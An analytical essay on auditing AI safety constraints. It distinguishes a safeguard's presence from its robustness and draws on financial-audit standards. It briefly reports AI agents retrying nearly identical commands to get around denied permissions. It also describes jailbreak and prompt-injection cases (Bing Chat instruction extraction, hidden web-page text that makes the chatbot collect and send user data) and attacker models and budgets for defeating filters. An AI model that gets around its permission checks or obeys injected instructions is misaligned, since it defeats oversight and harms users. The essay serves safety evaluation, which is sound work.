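# The Presence and the Robustness of AI Safety Constraints as Separate Audit Questions

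## Background on AI safeguards, attackers and audits

Companies that offer AI models to the public set limits on what the models may do. A *safety constraint* is one of these limits, such as "give no help with chemical weapons". A *safeguard* is a technical measure that enforces a constraint, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs or outputs, or checking an agent's actions. A safeguard that works on ordinary requests can still fail against someone who studies it and keeps trying. An auditor therefore needs to find out both whether the safeguard is present and working and how much effort it takes to defeat.

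### One harmful request, layer by layer

Suppose that a user of ChatGPT asks for help in making a chemical weapon, and that the model answering is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards the request would meet. (A system card, or model card, is the document in which a developer describes a released model, its tests and its safeguards.)

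One safeguard is trained into the model itself. OpenAI trained Astra to decline dangerous requests, using some examples from real use and some synthetic ones. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, safeguards staff work with the training teams to decide which behaviours a model should and shouldn't show. Refusal training teaches the model a tendency to refuse rather than giving it a list of banned topics to check, and that tendency can lead to errors in both directions. The model may refuse to help a chemistry student, or it may help a poisoner who words the request oddly.

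Other safeguards monitor the conversation from outside the model. In OpenAI's system, a fast *topical classifier*, a model that sorts text by subject, scans messages for dangerous areas of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Anything it flags goes to a slower "safety reasoner", a second model that identifies the answer's threat category, if any, and blocks high-risk answers. Further classifiers use the model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes while generating an answer. When these resemble the patterns that precede harmful text, the system pauses the output to the user until a separate check clears it.

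Filters that read only one side of an exchange can miss attacks that span both sides. Anthropic found that its earlier filters, which judged inputs and outputs separately, were vulnerable to such attacks. For example, an answer about food flavourings looks harmless without the question, which used "food flavourings" as code for chemical reagents. Anthropic's replacement filter reads the question and answer together.

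A *reasoning monitor* reads the chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. OpenAI runs one on Astra when the model uses tools, mainly to catch it exceeding its instructions. OpenAI concedes that a harmful action can go through before the monitor intervenes, because the monitor runs alongside the task without pausing it.

Safeguards can also apply to a user's account. A user who keeps asking for weapons help can trigger automated review, sometimes human review, and eventually a ban. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company also applies a stricter setting to accounts it rates as higher-risk, under which the model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests. Vetted biologists and security researchers can apply for looser limits.

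The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides safeguards into those in the model and those in the surrounding system (*FMF Technical Report on Mitigations*, 2025). Test results can cover only one of the two. OpenAI's published jailbreak scores for Astra, for instance, come from the model with the production filters off, so they don't measure the product people use.

Every layer also blocks some legitimate work. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave a set of biology requests to Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. Developers take such mistaken refusals into account when they tune filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Anthropic researchers, lists a refusal rate of 0.05% on live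 traffic among the merits of its design.

### An agent that needs permission

An *agent* is a model that produces text and also takes actions, such as running commands, editing files and browsing the web. A constraint on an agent might be "delete only what the user has asked you to delete", and the natural place to enforce it is just before the action.

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask its user to approve each command. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of the prompts, and many stopped paying attention to them. "Auto mode" leaves most of these approvals to an automatic check. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning superseded lines of work in a software project. The agent lists the branches on the shared server and writes a command to delete a batch of them.

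Fixed rules that forbid an action or require asking the user take effect before the classifier model judges the action, as Anthropic's configuration guide explains. Actions that only read files pass automatically, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. The command to delete branches on a server fits neither category, so it goes to the classifier.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that a plausible excuse cannot influence the decision, and the contents of files and web pages, where an outsider might have planted text. A quick first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons through the case. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the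 second stage reduced this to 0.4% but let through a few additional dangerous actions. The branch deletion fails the check because the request was vague and the damage irreversible. The agent receives the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, control returns to the human.

OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, has a second model judge certain commands that would run outside a sealed-off workspace. OpenAI tested what agents do right after a denial. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying nearly the same command, while Astra never did. An agent can therefore try to get around its own permission check even when no outside attacker is involved.

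### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A *jailbreak* is a user's input that gets a model to break its own constraints. In a harmless case from 2023, a user named Liu got Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions, one of which said the chatbot did not disclose its internal alias, "Sydney". A university student, Marvin von Hagen, then confirmed the list by posing as a developer at OpenAI, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The report calls what both men did "prompt injection", but "jailbreak" fits better because they typed the words themselves.

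In a *prompt injection*, the attacker puts instructions in material that the system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the user is usually the victim. *Turning Bing Chat into a Data Pirate* demonstrated this with instructions on a web page in text of font size zero, which human visitors could not see. When a user opened the page with the chatbot running, the chatbot talked like a pirate. The hidden text also told it to collect information about the user and send it to the attacker. Claude Code defends against prompt injection with a probe that scans whatever the agent fetches and attaches a warning to suspicious content. The classifier that never receives the fetched content provides a second layer of defence.

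Some jailbreaks work only once, on one question, while a *universal jailbreak* works on most harmful requests in a domain. Each study sets its own threshold for "most". *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the non-profit FAR.AI, requires success on more than 75% of requests in at least one domain. *Constitutional Classifiers++* tested whether an attack could get answers to all eight target questions, in detail comparable to what an undefended model gives. A study could find no universal jailbreak under this stricter definition even if some attacks would count under the looser one.

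A *threat model* describes who is attacking and their goal, access, knowledge and resources. The *attack budget* is the number of queries or the amount of computation, money or expert time the attacker may use. An *adaptive attacker* learns how the safeguard works and changes the attack in response. A *static test* uses attacks fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues ran only static attacks and left out methods that search against a live model for a prompt that works.

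### What an attack success rate counts

The usual summary of such testing, or *red-teaming*, is the *attack success rate*. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define it as the fraction of attacks judged successful in drawing out undesirable behaviour. In symbols, if attack *i* aims at harmful request *Pᵢ* and the system responds with *Rᵢ*, a judge *J* assigns 1 for success or 0 for failure, and over *n* attacks

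ASR = (1/*n*) × Σ *J*(*Rᵢ*; *Pᵢ*).

The judge may be a person, another model, or a program that searches the reply for certain words. Testers want to know whether the reply was harmful, but *J* only approximates that, often poorly. A lenient judge and a strict one can produce different rates from the same transcripts.

The counting unit matters just as much. If an attacker tries each of twenty harmful requests ten times and twenty of the 200 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 10%. If each request succeeded once, the attacker got everything on the list, and the rate per request is 100%. If all the successes came from two requests, the rate per request is 10%. Repeated trials are normal practice. For example, Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 scenarios ten times when it tested auto mode for Anthropic.

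OpenAI's card for Astra shows how much the resulting numbers can differ. In OpenAI's own prompt injection tests, Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks, averaged per query, a failure rate of 0.21%. Gray Swan, a security-testing firm, used a benchmark of 1,810 curated attacks and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of fifteen attempts at a scenario would succeed against Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 0.21% and 8.5% figures are not directly comparable. Part of the gap arises because Gray Swan's figure covers fifteen attempts rather than one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which for 0.21% and fifteen attempts is about 3%. The rest of the gap presumably reflects different attacks and scenarios.

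### Who audits, and what they can see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues want auditors of advanced AI to be independent and to have deep access to non-public information. In January 2026 they judged that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist. There was already a good deal of testing and review that an audit could draw on, and the people who do this work use very different kinds of evidence.

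Developers' own teams have the most access. OpenAI's internal red-teamers could see Astra's chain of thought and the company's unpublished safeguard policies when they attacked it. One measured part of the automated search used computation equivalent to an estimated 200,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. But these teams work for the company that wants to release the model, and Brundage and colleagues point to the pressure on safety teams to narrow a test's scope or sign off early to meet a launch date.

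Contracted testers see less than the developer's internal team. For Astra, four private red-teaming organisations, which the card does not name, used a special interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. This is far more than a customer learns. The contracts are usually confidential, and the developer can influence the timing and scope of the work and whether the results are published.

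Government testers include the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The UK institute evaluates models' safeguards against misuse as well as their capabilities, as it explains in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. Both have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. In some of these collaborations, government testers have had access to chains of thought and internal documents, which most outside evaluators lack.

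Some non-profits test AI models as outsiders, while others review companies' work by invitation. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts to four companies' models and scored the responses. Such tests can show that a defence failed, but they are weaker evidence of which layer failed. Where all its attacks failed, FAR.AI wrote in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the result was no "certificate of safety". METR, another non-profit, has reviewed a risk report that Anthropic wrote about its own models, which involves assessing a company's argument more than attacking its product.

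### Two questions about the same rule

Any of these examiners could ask whether the rule against helping with chemical weapons is present, and how robust it is. *Presence* means that the safeguard exists, is switched on, and stops requests that make no attempt to get round it. *Robustness* is how well the safeguard holds against someone trying to defeat it, and a finding about it means little unless the examiner states the attacker's skill, access and budget.

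The same model can do well on a test of whether safeguards are present and badly on a test of whether they are robust. In OpenAI's refusal test for biology, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of the most severe prompts. It refused only 10.3% of a fixed set of jailbreaks in the same area, also graded as severe. Both tests ran on the model without its production filters. The comparison is rough because OpenAI chose jailbreaks that had been powerful against earlier models, and the refusal test also included some red-team prompts, but readers could not have worked out the jailbreak result from the refusal result.

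Tests for the presence of safeguards are easily confused with tests for their robustness because both send a model dangerous requests, count refusals and report a percentage under a heading such as "safeguards". There is no accepted standard for what percentage is good enough. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* starts from the lack of an agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective. People also tend to assume that an audit covered more than it did. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea of an "expectations gap" from financial auditing, where the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud, although the auditors undertook something much more modest. Similarly, a reader told that an auditor tested a chemical-weapons filter and found it working may assume that somebody tried hard to break it.

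## What it means for a safety constraint to be present

An auditor who reports that a rule against helping with chemical weapons is "in place" could mean any of four things:

1. *Written*: the developer has a policy that forbids the help.
2. *Built*: the developer has made a safeguard to enforce the policy.
3. *On*: the safeguard runs in every product, access tier and interface that the policy covers.
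4. *Working*: when people send plain requests, the safeguard stops what the policy forbids and lets the rest through.

The constraint is present when all four conditions are true. A plain request is one whose writer doesn't try to get round the safeguard, either by disguising the request or by wearing the safeguard down. A plain request may still be malicious, misspelled or so vague that an expert would have to ask what the writer wanted.

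The written policy belongs in the definition because the auditor needs a standard to compare the system's behaviour with. Models refuse requests for many reasons, and without a policy nobody can say which refusals were right.

### What evidence each claim needs

An auditor can find out whether a developer has written the rule down by reading documents, which takes little work but reveals little about the software. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) concludes that governance audits, which cover matters such as board oversight, release decisions and the accuracy of public disclosures, cannot validate classifiers or monitoring systems by themselves. Some policies don't commit the developer to a particular test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 50% for its evidence that its safeguards would be good enough,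 partly because the developer had described only "potential" tests. In one of them, red-teamers would train an agent to misbehave and check that the monitors caught it.

Evidence that the safeguard exists has to come from the system itself, such as the filter's code, the refusal examples in the training data, or the deployed version of the classifier. *AS 2201*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard for auditing a company's controls over its financial reporting, describes a useful technique called the *walkthrough*. The auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the company's books, using the same documents and software as the staff, and questions the staff at each important step. Someone auditing an AI system could follow one request for chemical-weapons help in the same way and note which component, if any, stops it.

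A safeguard can exist without being on. A developer might run a new classifier in a trial mode that records its results without blocking anything, or install it in one product and leave the others for later. An auditor needs a full list of configurations and must inspect the settings in each. This is laborious because large developers offer the same model through a chat application, a programming interface (API), other companies' cloud platforms and special tiers for vetted customers. GovAI recommends that developers report on their safeguards for each major configuration instead of once per model.

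Settings show only how a product is configured on the day of the inspection, while logs also cover the days between inspections. If the product handled a million requests last month and the filter scored 900,000 of them, the other tenth bypassed it.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting models and the software around them. They want automated monitoring for "configuration drift", the gradual departure of settings from what the auditor saw. By contrast, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* expects findings about the surrounding system to last longer than findings about a model, since infrastructure changes when somebody decides to change it. If so, a developer that records its own changes can tell an auditor when to look again, though it has no such record of what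 attackers have learned.

A *plain-request test* checks whether the safeguard works. The auditor writes one set of requests that the policy forbids and another of harmless requests on neighbouring subjects, such as the treatment of nerve agent poisoning. The auditor then sends both sets through each interface as a customer would, and someone who knows the subject judges the replies. The PCAOB ranks evidence about controls from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents and re-performing the control. Asking alone is never enough. A plain-request test is closest to re-performance because the auditor uses the safeguard and sees the result.

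The number of requests tested limits what an auditor can conclude. If the model refuses all *n* forbidden requests, the auditor can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This upper limit is nearly 10% after 30 refusals out of 30, and 1% after 300 out of 300. Both figures assume that the test requests resemble what people really ask, which may not be true of a list the developer has already used in training.

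### Design and operating effectiveness

Auditors of financial controls assess a control's design separately from its operation. Under AS 2201, the design is effective if, when competent people with the right authority run the control as prescribed, it meets the company's objectives and can prevent or detect errors or fraud large enough to matter to the accounts. The operation is effective if the control runs as designed and the person running it has the necessary authority and competence.

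Failures can also be in design or operation. The design is deficient when a necessary control is missing, or when a control would miss its objective even if it ran as intended. The operation is deficient when a well-designed control doesn't run as intended.

*What you need to know about the auditor opinion*, from the accounting firm Keiter, gives an example of a badly designed control. A company requires a periodic review of who has access to a system, and an employee produces a list of users for the reviewer. The query that generates the list has a programming error and leaves out vendors who have access. Even if the staff carry out every review on time, the control fails because the reviewer never sees the vendors.

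AI safeguards can be deficient in design or in operation. A policy with no safeguard behind it has a design deficiency, because the necessary control is missing. So does a filter that reads typed messages but ignores attached documents, if the policy covers both. If engineers turn off a sound filter during an outage and forget to turn it back on, the deficiency is in operation. That filter needs a better operating procedure, whereas the one that cannot read attachments needs more engineering, however diligently the staff run it.

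The same distinction separates the two types of SOC 2 report that technology companies give their business customers. A SOC 2 examination assesses a service provider's controls under standards from the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants. AccountingTools' *The difference between SOC Type 1 and Type 2 reports* explains that in a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on management's description of the system and on whether the controls are suitably designed. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout a stated period, and lists the tests and their results.

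For a chemical-weapons filter, a Type 1 report could support the claim that the developer had built something suitable. A Type 2 report could also support the claim that the filter was on, and to some extent worked, between two dates. Neither report would necessarily mention the filter. According to *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), the auditor judges whether the controls gave reasonable assurance that the company met its own service commitments and system requirements. The criteria concern security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A developer that had promised its customers nothing about weapons could therefore receive a clean Type 2 report even if its model answered every question about them.

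### Why six months of correct operation is not resistance

Suppose the developer does include the filter in the examination. The auditor samples logs from a six-month period and finds that the filter scored every sampled request and blocked every one above its threshold. Staff also held their monthly reviews, so the filter operated effectively.

In the second month, however, a user discovered a way of wording requests that the filter scores as harmless. Each time the user sends one, the filter gives it a low score and lets it pass, as designed, so the logs contain no deviation for the auditor to find. Reviewing more months of logs wouldn't help, because they would only contain more low scores.

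AS 2201 has the same limit. The PCAOB defines a deficiency by whether a control lets staff catch misstatements "in the normal course of performing their assigned functions". The standard's listed procedures for testing a control's operation are inquiry, observation, inspection and re-performance, and don't include trying to defeat the control. According to a note to the definitions, internal control "can be circumvented by collusion or improper management override". Two employees who collude may therefore get around a control that an auditor has correctly called effective.

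The standard does account for adversaries in the planning of the audit. The PCAOB tells auditors that controls usually face a higher risk of failing against fraud, which is deliberate, than against error. Auditors must evaluate whether the company has controls that address fraud and override by managers, and they must vary their tests from year to year so that nobody can predict them. But once the auditor has identified a control against fraud, the tests of that control are the ordinary ones, which don't show how much effort it could withstand. To learn that, the auditor would have to attempt the fraud. Financial auditors can perhaps manage without doing so, since most people in a position to override the controls are identifiable employees with something to lose. An attacker on a chatbot may be anonymous and can try again many times.

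Some people who work on audits already treat resistance as a separate subject. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) separates compliance audits, which check whether a system adheres to laws and policies, from safety and security audits, which check whether it is resilient to misuse and attack. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new service that combines SOC 2 examinations with technical testing of AI agents, repeated every quarter. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and so has an interest in increasing demand for it. Still, the combination would make little sense if a SOC 2 examination already included that testing.

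### Hard cases

If a user asks a small model that knows almost no chemistry for help with a nerve agent, it will say it can't help or produce nonsense. It would get a perfect score on a test that counts only harmful answers, even if its developer never built a safeguard. In that case the constraint is absent, and the model fails to help only because it lacks the knowledge. That ignorance is a reason to worry less about the model, but only until the developer trains a more knowledgeable version or connects it to a search engine.

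An auditor can tell ignorance from refusal by looking for the refusal training itself or by comparing the model with a version that lacks safeguards. SecureBio asks developers for such versions when it tests models before release. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) separates evaluations of a model from evaluations of its safeguards because they can support different conclusions. If the developer trained the model to refuse and it does so reliably, the constraint is present, even if the model currently lacks the knowledge to answer.

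Another model refuses whenever it meets an alarming word. It turns down requests to make a nerve agent, and it also turns down a nurse who asks how to treat someone exposed to one. Testers who write their forbidden requests with the usual vocabulary will find that it refuses them all. But not everyone with a harmful purpose knows the vocabulary. Someone might describe the effect they want a substance to have on a crowd without naming any substance, and the model might answer. This is still a plain request, since the writer has hidden nothing. (Deliberate rewording to get past a safeguard is a test of robustness.)

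The auditor can expose the problem by varying the words and the substance of the requests separately. In some pairs of requests, both should use the same alarming words but only one should break the rule. In other pairs, both should ask for the same forbidden thing in different words. If refusals depend on the words rather than the substance, the safeguard is enforcing a rule about vocabulary, and the rule in the policy is at best partly present. A rule such as "Give no help with chemical weapons" applies whatever the user intends, so the auditor only has to check that refusals depend on what the user asks for, not whether the safeguard can infer intent. If a policy does make intent matter, for example by allowing a topic for defensive work, the auditor can include requests that state their purpose.

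A filter that covers the chat application but not the API is easier to judge. It is present in one configuration and absent in the other, and an auditor who tested only the chat application can report only on that configuration. The model behind the API may still have its refusal training, so the constraint could be present there through a different safeguard, but only a test through the API would show how well that safeguard works alone. The omission may also be deliberate. GovAI favours programmes that give vetted scientists looser restrictions, with extra oversight to compensate. If the written policy exempts those scientists, turning off the filter for them is consistent with the policy. Turning it off for every API customer because the filter slows down responses would violate the policy unless it allows that too.

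The most deceptive case is a filter with the wrong threshold. A typical classifier gives each request *x* a score *s*(*x*) between 0 and 1, and the system blocks the request if *s*(*x*) ≥ *τ*, where *τ* is a threshold the developer chooses. Suppose an engineer sets *τ* to 0.999 to reduce complaints about mistaken refusals. The filter then blocks almost nothing, even though the policy is unchanged, the code is correct, the settings page shows the filter as enabled in every product, and the logs contain a score for every request.

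The number of blocks in the logs may not reveal a useless threshold, because forbidden requests are rare in ordinary traffic and even a good filter blocks very little. A filter with such a threshold could match the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's classifier on live traffic. A lack of reported harm does not rule out a deficiency either. The PCAOB judges a deficiency's severity by whether controls could fail to catch a misstatement, whether or not one has occurred. The auditor can find the fault quickly with the plain-request test, by sending forbidden requests and seeing them answered. Under AS 2201, the deficiency is one of design if the developer's specification set the threshold at 0.999, and one of operation if it set a lower number.

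### Yes or no, or a matter of degree

A safety constraint can be present to different degrees, so a yes-or-no verdict requires somebody to choose a cut-off. Whether the developer has written a policy and built a safeguard is nearly a yes-or-no question. Whether the safeguard is on may differ between configurations, so each needs its own yes or no. How well it works is measured as a rate, and no safeguard that relies on a trained model will work every time.

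Financial auditors already turn graded evidence into a yes-or-no verdict. The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective even if it sometimes deviates, and it requires more evidence as the risk associated with a control rises. The auditor must still say whether the company's internal control as a whole is effective, and a single material weakness means that it is not. An AI auditor could do the same, provided the report states the cut-off and the failure rates behind the verdict. The cut-off can differ between rules, since a failure rate of one in fifty might be tolerable for a rule against swearing but far too high for a rule about nerve agents.

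Even when presence is treated as a matter of degree, it differs from robustness. Presence measures how well the safeguard works when people are not trying to get round it, and robustness measures how well it works when they are. Let *q* be the share of plain forbidden requests that the safeguard fails to stop. An attacker can send plain requests too, so an attacker's best available success rate is at least *q*. If *q* is high, the auditor can therefore conclude without testing any attacks that the safeguard is also weak against attackers. A low *q*, however, sets no upper limit on an attacker's success rate.

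Refusals of harmless requests complicate the measurement. A model that refuses everything has *q* = 0, but it isn't enforcing a rule about chemical weapons in particular. One simple correction is to subtract the refusal rate on harmless requests from the refusal rate on forbidden ones, a difference statisticians call Youden's *J*. This table uses invented figures to show how *J* behaves.

| Safeguard | Refuses forbidden requests | Refuses harmless requests | Difference |
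|---|---|---|---|
| Well-tuned filter | 95% | 2% | 93 points |
| Model that reacts to alarming words | 90% | 45% | 45 points |
| Filter with a threshold of 0.999 | 1% | 0% | 1 point |
| Model that refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The last two safeguards score almost the same, one because it hardly ever acts and the other because it acts on everything, and so enforces a much broader rule than the policy contains. Over-refusal therefore shows that a safeguard is present but is enforcing the wrong rule, or the right rule crudely. It also makes each refusal of a forbidden request weaker evidence that the safeguard detected what was wrong with the request. For this reason, GovAI wants developers to publish false-positive rates on harmless prompts alongside their safeguards' performance.

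The difference shouldn't replace the two rates. In SecureBio's biology tests, counting every request a model did not allow as a refusal, the difference rose from about 65 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 78 for GPT-6 Astra. Astra did better on this measure even though it refused more harmless requests. But Sol was about 66 times as likely to refuse a marked request as a harmless one, and Astra only about 18 times. A biologist whom Sol refused therefore had better reason to think that SecureBio wanted that request refused. Someone worried about weapons would care more that Astra still let through about one marked request in six.

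## What it means for a safety constraint to be robust

A chemical-weapons filter is robust if nobody in a stated group of attackers can find an input that defeats it, even one that no ordinary user would type. The choice of group matters because a researcher with a copy of the model may quickly defeat a filter that a novice using a chat window cannot.

### An average and a maximum

Let *x* be everything a user sends, which may be one message or a whole conversation. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the system responds with forbidden help and 0 if it doesn't. (Models can answer the same message differently each time, but ignoring this keeps the formulas short.) Let *D* be the distribution of plain forbidden requests, that is, how often people send each one. The failure rate *q* from the previous section is then an average:

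*q* = E[*f*(*x*)], with *x* drawn from *D*.

For robustness, let 𝒜 be a class of attackers, such as "anyone with an ordinary account", and let *b* be the attack budget. Write *P*(*a*, *b*) for the probability that attacker *a* gets forbidden help before the budget runs out. Then

*r*(𝒜, *b*) = max *P*(*a*, *b*), over all attackers *a* in 𝒜.

*r* is the success probability of the best attacker in the class. In the strictest sense, a safeguard is robust against 𝒜 at budget *b* only if *r* is zero, though an auditor might accept an *r* below 1%. A larger budget or a wider class can raise *r* but never lower it. *r* is at least *q* because attackers can also send plain requests.

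The quantity *r* is different from *w*, the maximum of *f*(*x*) over every possible input, which is 1 if any defeating input exists. Suppose a filter fails on exactly one string of 40 characters. There are about 10⁷⁹ such strings, so an attacker who can only guess has almost no chance of finding it, and *r* is practically zero although *w* is 1. An attacker who has the filter's parameters might be able to calculate the string, and against that attacker *r* could be close to 1.

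Auditors can put an upper limit on *q* by sampling plain requests, but they can't do this for *r*, because testers try only the attacks they think of. *JailBound* (2026) defines the worst case for a harmful request as the most effective attack in a finite set of candidates. Adding candidates can make that worst case worse but never better, so even a test in which every candidate attack fails gives only a lower limit on *r*.

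A low average failure rate can also hide a large expected loss. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, suppose that an adversary accounts for a share *α* of all uses of a system and succeeds with probability *σ*, and that each success causes at least *λ* in damage. The expected loss per use is then at least *ασλ*, however rarely the safeguard fails for everyone else. If one use in a million is an attack, half of the attacks succeed and each success costs $10 million, the expected loss is at least $5 per use.

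### Who is attacking, and with what

The class 𝒜 comes from the threat model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), classifies attacks on machine-learning systems by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Among the capabilities, access makes an especially large difference. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels:

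- *White-box*: the attacker has the model's parameters, can watch its internal states, and can calculate how small changes to the input would affect the output.
- *Black-box with scores*: the attacker can only send inputs, but receives the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words.
- *Black-box, text only*: the attacker receives nothing but the finished reply.

A white-box attacker can do everything the other two can, so a safeguard that withstands white-box attackers will also withstand the others at the same budget. But testing a safeguard against text-only attackers doesn't show whether it would withstand white-box ones. Some attackers fall between the levels. For example, the outside testers OpenAI hired for GPT-6 Astra could tell which layer of the safeguards had blocked them.

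Two recent studies of jailbreaks assume very different attackers. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the attacker sends one prompt and gets one reply. *SoK* (2026) allows attackers to revise their prompts after each reply and to practise on other models, and it includes white-box attackers. It excludes fine-tuning, in which the attacker trains the model further on chosen examples. A model could do well in both studies and still comply with harmful requests after someone downloads its weights and trains it to stop refusing. This attack may be the most important one for a company that releases its weights, but it may not matter much for a company that never does.

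The size of the budget is more contentious. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers a lot of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works rather than how hard it is to break. They accept that some defences are secure only because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has, but they exclude any defence that a cluster of commodity processors can break in 24 hours. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) instead gives every attack technique within a category the same limited number of queries. Real attackers have to pay for queries, and many suspicious ones may get them noticed. Success rates based on repeated attempts can also be compared only when the budgets are equal.

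The two approaches measure *r* at different values of *b*, and each suits a different purpose. GCG, an automated method that Nasr and colleagues describe, takes 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in all, to optimise a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). An attacker who has their own copy of the model needs only computing time to run this search. If the attacker has to use a company's interface, the company might ban the account long before the search finds anything.

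A threat model must also specify what the attacker knows about the safeguard. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything but the key. Nasr and colleagues apply *Kerckhoffs's principle* to AI by assuming that the attacker knows the design, so that a good result reflects the strength of the defence rather than the attacker's ignorance. The assumption is also realistic. Designs leak, as Microsoft's secret instructions to Bing Chat did. Employees change jobs, and anyone can learn a good deal about a filter by noting which requests it blocks.

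The analogy with ciphers understates the problem for AI developers, because a trained classifier has no key to replace. Someone who suspects that a cipher key has leaked can change it in seconds. The classifier's closest equivalent is its parameters, and a developer who retrains it on similar data will probably reproduce many of the same blind spots. Secrecy can still delay attackers, and a developer may reasonably want that delay. But if a safeguard passed its tests only because the attackers didn't know how it worked, the finding no longer holds once the design becomes known.

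### Stability, reliability and recovery

Testers sometimes measure the *stability* of a model's refusal by rewording the request at random and checking whether the model still refuses. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, defines stability for yes-or-no decisions as the expected probability that the decision stays the same after a small change to the input. Maloyan proves that vulnerability to "localized" attacks is at most one minus this probability. A filter that keeps its decision 98% of the time would therefore have a vulnerability of at most 2% to such attacks. The bound does not cover attacks that aren't localized, for which Maloyan offers only a model fitted to data. Wrapping a request in a long story, for example, changes much more than a few words.

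Random rewording can also miss rare failures. If a filter fails on ten out of a million possible rewordings, a test of 1,000 random ones has about a 1% chance of finding any of them. An attacker who can tell which changes make a refusal less likely doesn't need to search at random. A stable safeguard may also be consistently wrong. The filter with its threshold at 0.999 lets nearly everything through, so it makes the same decision under nearly every rewording.

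*Reliability* means that a safeguard runs when it should and rarely breaks down in ordinary use. Engineers often improve it by adding a backup. If each of two filters misses 1% of forbidden requests and their errors are independent, only one request in 10,000 gets past both. But an attacker looks for inputs that both filters miss, so the errors are no longer independent. Maloyan has committees of different models vote on a verdict, and uses a classical theorem to explain why larger committees are more accurate. The theorem assumes independent errors, and Maloyan acknowledges that it doesn't establish robustness by itself. In Maloyan's experiments, attacks still succeeded 19.3% of the time against a committee of seven, down from 73.8% against a single small model.

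*Recovery* is how soon the staff notice a successful attack, how far they limit the damage and how quickly they restore the safeguard. Its value depends on whether the harm can be undone. A backup can restore files that an attacker got a programming agent to delete, but if an attacker gets instructions for making a nerve agent, the company can fix the vulnerability but cannot take back the text. Good recovery can limit the number of later victims, but it doesn't change the probability that the first attack succeeds.

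### Presence and resistance together

A system *resists* a class of attackers if they fail to get what they want from it, for whatever reason. Robustness is narrower, because it requires that a safeguard be the reason. Combining presence with resistance gives four cases:

| | Attackers in the stated class fail | Attackers in the stated class succeed |
|---|---|---|
| **Safeguard present** | The filter blocks plain requests, and no attacker gets past it within the budget | The filter blocks plain requests, but an attacker finds a wording that it misses |
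| **Safeguard absent** | The model knows too little chemistry to help anybody | The model knows the chemistry, and nothing stops it from answering |

Every attack fails in both cases in the left-hand column, so someone who only attacks the system can't tell them apart. Before attributing those failures to safeguards, an auditor should compare the model with a version without the safeguards, as in a test for presence.

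Someone who sends only plain requests can't tell whether a system's safety constraint is robust or fragile. Mistaking a fragile constraint for a robust one is the more common error, and the more dangerous one, because the filter's owner has real evidence that it works. Robustness also depends on the attacker, even when the software stays the same. A constraint may hold against people with a chat window and a free evening but fail against a funded team with a month to work on it.

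An audit that reports a constraint as robust, like one that reports it as present, also needs to report how often the model refuses requests by mistake, because a model could resist every attack by refusing every request.

### Why attacks in words are harder to bound than altered images

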